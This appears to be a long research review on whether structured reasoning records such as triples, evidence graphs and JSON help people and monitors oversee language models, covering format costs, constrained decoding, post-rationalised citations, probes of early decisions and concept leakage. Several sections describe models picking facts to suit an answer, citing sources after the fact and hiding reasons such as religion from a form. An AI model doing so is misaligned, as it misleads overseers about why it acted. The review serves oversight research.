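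A triple or a named step would have isolated the false claim, but the jury would still have needed to know how these functions work. Stricter instructions that required quoted code for every condition the flaw depended on didn't solve the problem either, because the jury then labelled almost no analysis correct. Human reviewers did better with the same material. Two of them agreed with each other at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the jury agreed with either of them at about 0.15.

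The jury's failure can be explained without assuming that the stated reasoning was unfaithful. When Li and colleagues suppressed an internal signal linked to identifying a flaw, DeepSeek-14B's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer. In a second study, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a false claim about an expert's opinion had changed an answer. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so this result doesn't show whether the reasoning was useful. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors, but they did not test them.

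### People checking plain and structured explanations

Two controlled studies compared how well people find errors in different formats. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, and each student saw one format.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
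|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, but the differences in time between individual formats were not statistically significant. The study doesn't show that structure alone caused the improvement, because the interactive versions also had coloured variables, a summary of the problem and, in most cases, buttons for moving through the steps. Interactive text had these features too, and it did not differ significantly from the graph in overall judgments.

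Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have judged 90% correctly, more than the average in any group. The overall judgments therefore can't be used to separate students who were good at spotting errors from those who were just suspicious, and they don't provide much evidence about how often students rejected correct solutions. The figures for finding the wrong step are better evidence of skill, because rejecting every solution doesn't help a student locate the error.

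*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) controlled the content more tightly. GPT-5.4 wrote each argument as a graph of supporting and opposing statements, mostly shortened to triples, and participants could hover over a statement to read its full text. A second version presented the same full text under headings and bullet points. For each of 15 questions, the 204 participants gave an answer, read the argument, and could then change their answer. In five questions, the argument supported a wrong answer.

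On logic puzzles in words, people with the graph were 14 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong argument and 13 points more likely to replace it with the right answer. The benefit came from the hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On puzzles about visual patterns, people with the graph were 23 points less likely to correct a wrong argument and 19 points more likely to reject a right one. Wang and colleagues think a graph of statements suits logical steps, but makes people working on visual puzzles translate back and forth between the words and the picture.

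On both kinds of puzzle, people also preferred the format that served them worse, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the wrong one. They found the graph harder to use and less satisfying than the text on the word puzzles, but more helpful and engaging on the visual puzzles.

Overtrust may also depend on what the explanation contains. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people did not rely more on wrong advice when it came with an explanation that drew on specific parts of the evidence than when it came with no explanation. Earlier studies found that smooth summaries could mislead people. *Show me the evidence* warns that cherry-picked evidence could also be very persuasive.

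Neither of the two format studies tested a structure that a model had written and used before answering. In *Graphionale*, GPT-5.4 received the answer first and then wrote an argument for it as a graph. Two coders examined 60 graphs supporting wrong answers and found false or invented evidence in 43% and a faulty conclusion from valid evidence in 50%. A careful reader can find these errors but can't learn from them how a model reached its answer.

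In a test described in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), participants see a step from a model's reasoning and four earlier steps, and pick the earlier step whose removal would change the later one. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Researchers could run the same test on evidence graphs, where the links already indicate an answer, to measure how often the links are right.

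## How much capability does the structure cost?

A record that is easy to check has less value if writing it makes the model get more answers wrong. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define this loss as

```
format tax = accuracy in free form − accuracy when a format is required
```

If a model solves 80 of 100 problems in prose and 74 in JSON, using JSON lowers its accuracy by 6 percentage points. JSON is a format in which every value has a named field, as in {"director": "Marta Oskeling"}. A schema lists the fields a record must contain.

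A developer can get JSON from a model by asking for it in the prompt or by enforcing it with constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens. Either method could cause the loss in capability, and researchers disagree about which causes more of it.

### How blocking tokens changes the answer

At each step t, constrained decoding changes the model's probabilities like this:

```
p_masked(x_t | earlier tokens) = p(x_t | earlier tokens) × valid(x_t) / Z_t
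```

In this method, called masking, valid(x_t) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens, so dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose a record about *The Lantern Weir* must give the director's birthplace as a town followed by a country, and each name is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| First token | Second token | Probability of the pair, unmasked | Probability of the pair, masked |
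|---|---|---|---|
| Velsund (0.4) | Norway (0.9) | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Velsund (0.4) | harbour (0.1) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Lisbon (0.6) | Portugal (0.1) | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Lisbon (0.6) | was (0.9) | 0.54 | 0 |

Without the mask, a model that starts with "Lisbon" usually continues with "was". It might write "Lisbon was where she studied" and go on to name the right town. The mask blocks "was", so the model can only continue with "Portugal". The correct record becomes slightly more likely, but the probability of the wrong one rises from 6% to 60%.

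This happens because the software checks one token at a time, so it allows "Lisbon" even though the model would seldom follow it with "Portugal". If the software let the model write freely and threw away every invalid record, 86% of the remaining records would be correct (0.36 out of 0.42). Lee and colleagues note that sampling exactly from the model's distribution over valid records is intractable in general, though several methods approximate it.

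### A dispute about prompts

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Requiring JSON, XML or YAML generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks, and stricter enforcement tended to lower them further. On classification tasks, strict JSON often did as well as prose or better, probably because it limited the answers the model could give.

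Some of the losses had simple causes. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field in strict JSON, so it answered without reasoning first. Claude 3 Haiku's average on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, fell from 86.5% in prose to 23.4% with a JSON schema, but about 60% of its JSON outputs on that task had parsing errors. Parsing errors don't explain all the losses, because Llama 3 8B had almost none on the letter task and still scored 38 points lower in JSON.

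Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair, writing on behalf of .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding software. One of the JSON prompts told the model that it "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, list the fields or mention JSON. With a better prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on the letter task with masking and 73% without. Scores were also slightly higher with masking on two other tasks.

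The objection to the prompts is sound, but both scores in Kurt's rerun of the letter task come from a prompt that asks for JSON, so they measure the effect of masking, not the effect of asking for JSON. JSON also beat Kurt's best prose result of 68%, but the prose and JSON prompts again differed in wording and examples.

### Is it the request or the mask?

Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered in free form and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with their built-in reasoning switched off. Each record had separate fields for the reasoning and the answer.

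For the open-weight models, accuracy was significantly lower than with free form in 72 of 144 comparisons and significantly higher in only 4. Half of the 144 comparisons used masking. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in mathematics and 26 in the logic puzzles. When Lee and colleagues held the prompt constant, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

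The format may reduce accuracy by shortening the reasoning. In 71% of cases, the structured output was shorter than the same model's free-form output. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed most, in either direction. This is a correlation, but it fits the older finding that models lose accuracy when they write out less of their reasoning.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite pattern in three open-weight models on 200 problems from GSM8K:

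| Model | Free form | JSON requested | JSON enforced by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request raised the scores of two of the models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Masking lowered scores by between 1.2 and 25.3 points. The difficulty of the problems probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Both included Qwen3-8B, and in Lee and colleagues' tests its score on competition mathematics fell by 9.1 points when it was asked for JSON and by 15.6 when masking enforced the format. Difficulty doesn't explain why masking lowered Llama's score so much on school problems.

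Such a measurement can easily go wrong. In a first run that Verma describes, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free form, about 65 points below its usual level, because its reasoning mode had been left on and it kept reaching the token limit before it could answer.

Most of the closed models in Lee and colleagues' study did no worse when asked to answer in a particular format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 5.2 points lower. But when masking forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with remarks like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This did not happen with JSON, perhaps because the model's training in structured output had concentrated on JSON.

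### A larger schema and a token limit

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that closed models seem unharmed by structure only when the task leaves them spare capacity. Fan gave four closed models 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark and asked for a long JSON record. The record had to restate the problem, list the known values, describe the approach, work through the steps with checks and give the answer. A control prompt asked for the same content in prose, to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of the extra content. The table shows results for three of the four models.

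| Model | Free chain-of-thought | Same content in prose | Same content in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's 36.2-point fall came mostly from the 2,048-token limit, which 49% of its JSON responses hit. With a limit of 8,192, its score rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below free chain-of-thought. That is also above its score for the same content in prose, although Fan's reruns raised the limit only for JSON. On problems that both models solved in free form, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet used 94, so the same record left Haiku much less room.

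Fan thinks that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields competes with the mathematics. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for this explanation. The model never hit the limit but still lost 28 points, and raising the limit hardly helped.

The size of the schema made a large difference. In a separate batch, Haiku scored 86.0% with free chain-of-thought, 90.3% with one reasoning field and an answer field, 86.0% with a list of steps, and 55.3% with the full record. This helps reconcile Fan's results with those of Lee and colleagues, whose records were small. Task difficulty alone doesn't reconcile them. Haiku got only about 60% of Lee and colleagues' science questions right in free form, which suggests it had little capacity to spare, yet it lost no accuracy in JSON.

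Sonnet's score may be less steady than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the test with the full record, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, far below its earlier 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the company's service, but Sonnet's scores with free reasoning and smaller schemas stayed stable.

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The model scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON, a loss of 5.3 points before rounding. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). A similar loss on science questions makes a small real effect more plausible, but that loss was not statistically significant on its own either. Even if the effect is real, it is far smaller than the weaker models' losses.

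### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, published a proof in October that masking the answer can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning already written and Y* the correct answer. Then

```
p_masked(Y* | x, R) = p(Y* | x, R) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)
```

Each Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step on the way to Y*, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. In the film example, the form allows every first token and 0.9 of the probability after "Velsund", so the probability of the correct record rises from 0.36 to 0.36 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.40.

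The proof assumes that the form allows the correct answer and that the prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without the mask. It also counts an answer as correct only if it has the required form. In the example, the unmasked model might still have given the correct birthplace after "Lisbon was where she studied". The proof would count that answer as a failure, although a reader who cares only about the birthplace would accept it.

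The condition about reasoning is the most restrictive for oversight. When a model writes triples before its answer, the triples are part of its reasoning, so masking them changes R. Nguyen and colleagues say that the effect of masking the reasoning is indeterminate in general, because it may remove good lines of reasoning as well as bad ones. They forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the 2026 AIME by 6.6 points.

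Their experiments on eleven open-weight models largely support the proof. With the same prompt, masking matched or improved the accuracy of JSON answers, but some of the gains depend on strict scoring, which rejected even correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 86.7% because almost none of its unmasked outputs counted as valid JSON. On the letter task, Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% both without a mask and with one that enforced only the JSON form. Its score rose to 79.6% when the mask also required exactly four letters.

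*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON. It got 91.5% right when the prompt only asked for JSON and 48.0% when masking enforced the schema, though every entry was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, when a user asked for a 30-minute meeting, the model wrote 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

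If the unmasked entries were already valid, a mask that blocks only invalid tokens would have had almost nothing to block. The decoder may therefore have enforced something the validity check didn't, such as a fixed order of fields, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Either way, the loss would come from this setup, not from masking in general. A developer who tracked only whether outputs were valid would still have missed the loss.

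Ray's main experiment, on three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, combines several effects. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in malformed records, so the share of outputs that were both correct and usable by a program fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

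### Reasoning first and formatting later

Researchers on both sides of the dispute recommend letting the model reason before it answers in the required form. Kurt's JSON prompt put a reasoning field first. Tam and colleagues had models answer in prose before converting the answer to the required form, and this method was nearly as accurate as answering in prose alone.

Fan had each model reason freely in the first part of its output and write the JSON in the second. On the hard MATH problems, this recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini:

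| Model | JSON while reasoning | JSON after reasoning | Free chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.4% | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 58.3% | 53.0% |

GPT-4o did better than with free reasoning alone, perhaps because the two-part prompt gave it more guidance.

Lee and colleagues used two calls, one to answer in prose and one to reformat the answer. Compared with writing the format directly, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. Several models scored 4 to 8 points above their own prose answers on the science questions, so the second call must have either changed some answers or made them easier to score. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average, against 6.8 for the two calls, but accuracy fell significantly in 11 comparisons.

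A single call can also do both jobs. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and the software then applies the mask. In the group's later experiments, Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.8% on GSM8K this way, compared with 63.4% when it reasoned inside the JSON. The gap was smaller for stronger models, with Qwen3.5-9B scoring 93.9% and 91.9%. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning models by starting the mask at the marker that closes the reasoning. If the model runs out of tokens before it reaches that marker, the answer is empty, so the method no longer guarantees a valid record.

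None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation. Reasoning models already do most of their thinking before they write the visible record, so the structure probably reduces their performance on ordinary problems only slightly. When Fan turned on Opus 4.7's extended thinking, its JSON score on the AIME problems rose from 91.0% to 94.7%. But these models may still write the record after they have made the decision, which is a drawback for an overseer.

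### The cost of the content

These experiments mostly measure how much capability models lose when they put their prose into JSON. A JSON reasoning field can hold any sentence the model would otherwise have written, but a set of triples or an evidence graph replaces some of those sentences with a narrower kind of statement. A model that loses nothing in JSON could therefore still lose a lot when it has to reason in triples.

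Fan's prose control asked for the extra analysis without any special syntax, and accuracy fell by 8.0 points for Haiku and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini. This gives a rough idea of how much the added content alone can lower accuracy. Leaving out content can lower it far more. GPT-4o scored 56.3% with free reasoning, 58.7% with a JSON record that included a reasoning field, and 17.0% when the record had room only for the answer. Missing content probably also explains much of what the executable graphs lost on competition mathematics.

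Required content can also improve performance. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast generally did better with a format than without one, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the fields led the models to apply the puzzles' constraints more carefully. In a single run on law questions, Fan's record made Haiku discuss each option in turn, and Haiku's score rose by 15 points. On physics questions, which need a continuous derivation, Haiku's score fell by 13 points.

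Canoğlu and Qara ran the closest test of an evidence structure, in which five models wrote proof trees in JSON. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, the models' own verdicts were right about 82% of the time with a tree and 81% with a short chain-of-thought. The trees did not reduce accuracy there, but unlike triples, they let the models state each claim in a full sentence, and the record began with an analysis of what the models had to prove.

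Researchers could borrow Fan's control to measure how much capability a model loses by writing triples. The model would reason freely in one group of runs, state the facts and links in plain sentences in a second, and write the same facts and links as JSON triples in a third. The difference in performance between the first two groups would measure the effect of stating the content, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of the format.

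### Tokens, schemas and tasks that don't fit

A good deal of the text in a structured record carries no information. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), the schema allowed only one option for about 30% of the output tokens across six JSON schemas. After the name "Maria", for instance, a schema might allow only a comma and the label for the next field, "age". The paper's method feeds such tokens to the model together with the token before them, so they need no extra run of the model.

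Masking slowed generation modestly in Verma's tests, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Reformatting in a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, switching to the mask within one call added fewer than 15 tokens.

Someone also has to design a schema that the software can enforce. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), masking made models better at producing JSON that matched a given schema, but the researchers first had to rewrite six of the test schemas. They couldn't convert another five, so for those they enforced only the general rules of JSON. Small choices in the schema, such as putting the answer field before the reasoning field, can matter as much as the software.

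A schema can also lead a model to report something that isn't in the text. If the passage about Oskeling didn't include Velsund's country, a form with a compulsory country field would still require one. Verma tested a related problem by giving models requests that none of the available functions suited. Mistral 7B called a function anyway in 54% of cases, compared with 8.5% for Qwen3-8B. A form for evidence therefore needs an option for marking evidence as missing, and the model has to use that option when it applies.

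Some tasks don't suit a schema. Lee and colleagues asked five models to write essays and other open-ended texts in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. Quality fell, even when the judge saw the text without the markup. Built-in reasoning didn't solve the problem, but writing the text first and converting it afterwards cut the quality loss from 6.8 points to 0.5 for Qwen3-32B and from 13.7 to 6.1 for Qwen3-8B.

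## Can a valid structure still hide the real reason for an answer?

When models wrote the usual sum next to a graph with redefined signs, anyone who ran the graph could see that the written answer didn't come from it. But the real reason can be missing even when every entry is true and the answer follows from the structure, and then an auditor gets no such warning. The model may have picked facts to suit a conclusion, the entries may carry information that their labels don't show, or the form may have no field for what decided the answer.

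### Picking facts to suit an answer

Suppose the model also receives a festival programme, which says that Marta Oskeling, the director of *The Lantern Weir*, was born in Lisbon, Portugal. The programme contradicts the original passage, and the model can build a valid graph from either source:

```
from the passage:    (The Lantern Weir, directed by, Marta Oskeling)
                     (Marta Oskeling, born in, Velsund)
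                     (Velsund, located in, Norway)        → Norway

from the programme:  (The Lantern Weir, directed by, Marta Oskeling)
                     (Marta Oskeling, born in, Lisbon)
                     (Lisbon, located in, Portugal)       → Portugal
```

In both graphs, every triple has a supporting source and the decision rule C returns the model's answer. Neither graph shows that the sources disagree. If the model leans towards Portugal, perhaps because the user hinted at it, it can reach that answer just by leaving out Velsund.

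Editing the graph may not reveal this. The model could settle on Portugal, choose triples that lead there, and then read its final answer off those triples:

```
X  →  early answer  →  M  →  final answer
```

If a tester changes the last triple to Iceland, this model answers Iceland and passes. F_Strong doesn't test what the structure itself depended on.

### Citations added after the fact

The closest evidence comes from citations, a very simple kind of structure that links a statement to a source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that retrieve documents and put them in the model's prompt. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. A model may write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document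 that agrees. They call this post-rationalisation. The output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document.

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give answers with citations. They took a few words from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to a passage the model had not cited for those words, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases where it had previously judged the passage relevant but not cited it, in 55% where it had cited the passage for something else, and in 12% where the passage was random.

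Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, which is more than their test supports. The test measures how often a few matching words can lead a model to add a citation, not how often the original citations were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, as a control, counted how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words. For passages that the model already cites for another sentence, this control rate is 100% unless the count is limited to the sentence in question, so some of the 55% may not be due to the planted words. For passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero. With the planted words, the model cited these passages in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based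 on other web pages.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still in its prompt.

They also note that the model may just be following its instruction to cite the passages it was given, since the planted words really are in the cited passage. Even then, the citation shows where similar words occur, which may not be where the model got the fact. The same could happen with triples that link to a source.

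Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had built from the same Qwen model using rewards for correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points, so a small improvement is possible.

Legal reasoning raises the same question, since a verdict usually comes with a rule meant to justify it. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), seven open models had to name the authority behind each verdict, and they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. Sadhu and colleagues then kept the facts the same and swapped the authority to see whether the verdict changed. Their clearest test used confidentiality agreements. The model had to say whether an agreement contained one obligation and then whether it contained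 another, in cases where the right answers differed. Six models changed their verdict in 50.0% to 66.7% of these cases, though there were only 12 cases per model.

Sadhu and colleagues see this as evidence that a verdict may not depend on the authority the model names. But when the right answers differ, a model that gives the same verdict twice has got one of them wrong, and these models were only 57.7% to 76.7% accurate on such agreements. If a model is right with probability p each time and its mistakes are independent, its two verdicts will differ with probability p² + (1 − p)². For those accuracies, that is 51% to 64%, almost exactly what the researchers found. Naming the right clause is therefore weak evidence that a model applied it properly, but the models may have misread the clause rather than ignored it.

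### Answers that researchers can read in advance

Researchers can also look for an early decision inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as the answer the model will give.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied probes to the last token before the reasoning begins. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the probe separates the two answers perfectly.

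| Question | Probe's score across the five models |
|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, went from 65.4% to 89.6% correct on those questions when it could reason before answering. A model seems more likely to have settled on an answer before it writes its reasoning when it doesn't need that reasoning to reach the answer.

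Cox and colleagues tested whether the early signal affects the answer by strengthening or reversing it while the model was writing. This flipped answers much more often than an equally large change in a random direction did. One model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him shooting a free throw seem plausible. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

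A structure would help an auditor catch both failures by looking up the false fact or running C. But Cox and colleagues were pushing the models towards wrong answers. A model can justify its early answer with true facts and valid steps when that answer is right, or when the sources support more than one answer.

Models can change an early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with a misleading argument on the anachronism questions, where the probes were nearly perfect, every model changed its answer more than half the time. When they tried their method on a reasoning model, they could predict some answers but had little success changing them.

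Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Before the models wrote their first word of reasoning, a probe could predict with a score above 0.9 whether they would call a tool. Strengthening or suppressing the signal the probe used flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions at the strongest setting, depending on the model and the test.

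In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without intervention, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When the signal was strengthened, it reasoned that it should call the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. That call is a valid structured record with a correct name and a permitted value, but it doesn't show why the model made it.

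Much larger models show a similar pattern on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a monitor that read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b as it appeared. On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before the monitor could. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference between easy and hard questions was smaller.

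Some of these results may overstate how early models decide. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may only be detecting which word comes next. Just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote the name of a wrong candidate, one probe identified that name 97% of the time, but another identified the model's eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. In a different test with Qwen3-8B, the eventual answer was easier to detect than the next name, so the problem isn't universal. It also matters less for the probes that Cox and colleagues used, which read the activations when the answer was still many words away.

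In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers also asked models for their answer at points during their reasoning. The answers usually became reliably correct only near the end, even though probes could find relevant information earlier. A probe can therefore show that an answer is available to the model, but not that the model has settled on it.

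### The trouble with writing the structure last

Making the model write its evidence before its answer made little difference in Canedo's experiment. A reasoning model can also choose its answer in hidden text before it writes either one.

Developers could switch off free reasoning so that the model has to think in the structure. Many models would then lose accuracy, and they might just make the decision sooner. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene. With reasoning on, its activations beforehand revealed little about the decision beyond what the input text suggested. With reasoning off, a probe at the same point could predict the decision almost perfectly (0.997, against 0.621 from the text alone). A model that has to write triples immediately may therefore have chosen its answer before it writes the first one.

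Lee and colleagues found that letting the model reason before it writes the structure recovers most of the lost accuracy. But the structure then becomes a report on reasoning that happened elsewhere. Developers therefore face a trade-off between accuracy and how much the model relies on the structure to reach its answer.

A report can still be useful, because an auditor can check its triples against the sources. If they are true and no other source contradicts them, the answer is Norway however the model got there. This check is enough for deciding whether to accept the answer, but not for knowing whether the model will handle the next case properly. It also depends on the auditor knowing about any source that the model left out.

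The overseer can also keep the free reasoning and compare it with the structure. If the model weighs Velsund against Lisbon in its reasoning but includes only Lisbon in the graph, the overseer learns of the conflict and can ask how the model resolved it. This works only if the overseer can see the full reasoning, which companies often hide or summarise, and if that reasoning mentions the conflict. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed how training can remove such mentions.

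### When entries carry more than their labels say

A structure can hide a reason even when the answer can be reached in no other way. Researchers have studied this most closely in concept bottleneck models, which are usually image classifiers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes them as two functions, one after the other:

```
ĉ = g(x)     the concepts predicted from the image x
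ŷ = f(ĉ)     the label predicted from those concepts
```

For a photograph of a bird, g might score "hooked beak" and "white belly", and f would name the species from those scores alone. In principle, a user can see why the model chose a species, correct a wrong score and get a new label.

The scores are often probabilities, so they can carry extra information. Imagine a model that has to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". For a 6 or a 7, both concepts are false, which doesn't help determine the answer. But if g gives "is a 4" a score of 0.02 for the other even digits and 0.04 for the odd ones, f can learn to tell them apart, even though a person would read both scores as "no".

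Researchers call this information leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as

```
I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)
```

Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's prediction of it, and Y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. If we leave out all images of 4 and 5 in the digit example, the right-hand side is 0, but the left-hand side can be as high as 1 bit, which is enough to answer every question.

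The risk depends on how developers train the two parts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three methods: training f on the true concepts, training f on the concepts that g predicts, and training both parts together. If f learns from g's predictions, it can learn to use the small differences between them. Training both parts together also lets g learn to produce differences that help f.

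Forcing each concept to be a plain yes or no reduces leakage, but according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), some remains. A wrong "yes" can still carry information if g makes that mistake mainly for one label. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), yes-or-no concepts combined with separate training are much more resistant to leakage but significantly less accurate.

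*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage about the label in four designs, training each one once. The standard design scored 0.052, two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth leaks so little because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the label from the image. Its low score can make it look safe, so an overseer needs to test for bypass as well as leakage.

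*Caption Bottleneck Models* applies the idea to language. A multimodal model, which reads both images and text, writes several captions for an image, and a separate classifier sees only the captions. Training doesn't change the captioning model, so that model can't learn a private code for the classifier. A reader can also check the captions against the image. But sentences can carry far more unintended information than a yes or no can, for instance through their wording or the order of details.

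Triples could leak information in the same way. A model that is already likely to answer Portugal might list the facts about filming first, and when it reads its triples back, their order could make that answer even more likely. A program that runs C ignores the order, so the order can't affect the result.

Number fields are riskier even with a program. For example, in Parlant's customer-service queries, a model could give a guideline the required relevance score of 6 because the model is biased towards the action, and the entry would still look like a judgement of relevance. The leakage figures above come from image classifiers, so they don't measure how common these problems are in structures that language models write.

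### Reasons with no field to go in

A loan form might have fields for income, debts and credit history. If the applicant's religion affects the decision, no field will show it.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, changing one detail of an application at a time to look for hidden influences. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Among the responses where this changed the decision, only 12.4% gave religion as a reason. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debts as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. If the model had filled in a form with the entry "debts acceptable: yes or no", the effect of religion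 would have appeared as an ordinary judgement about debt.

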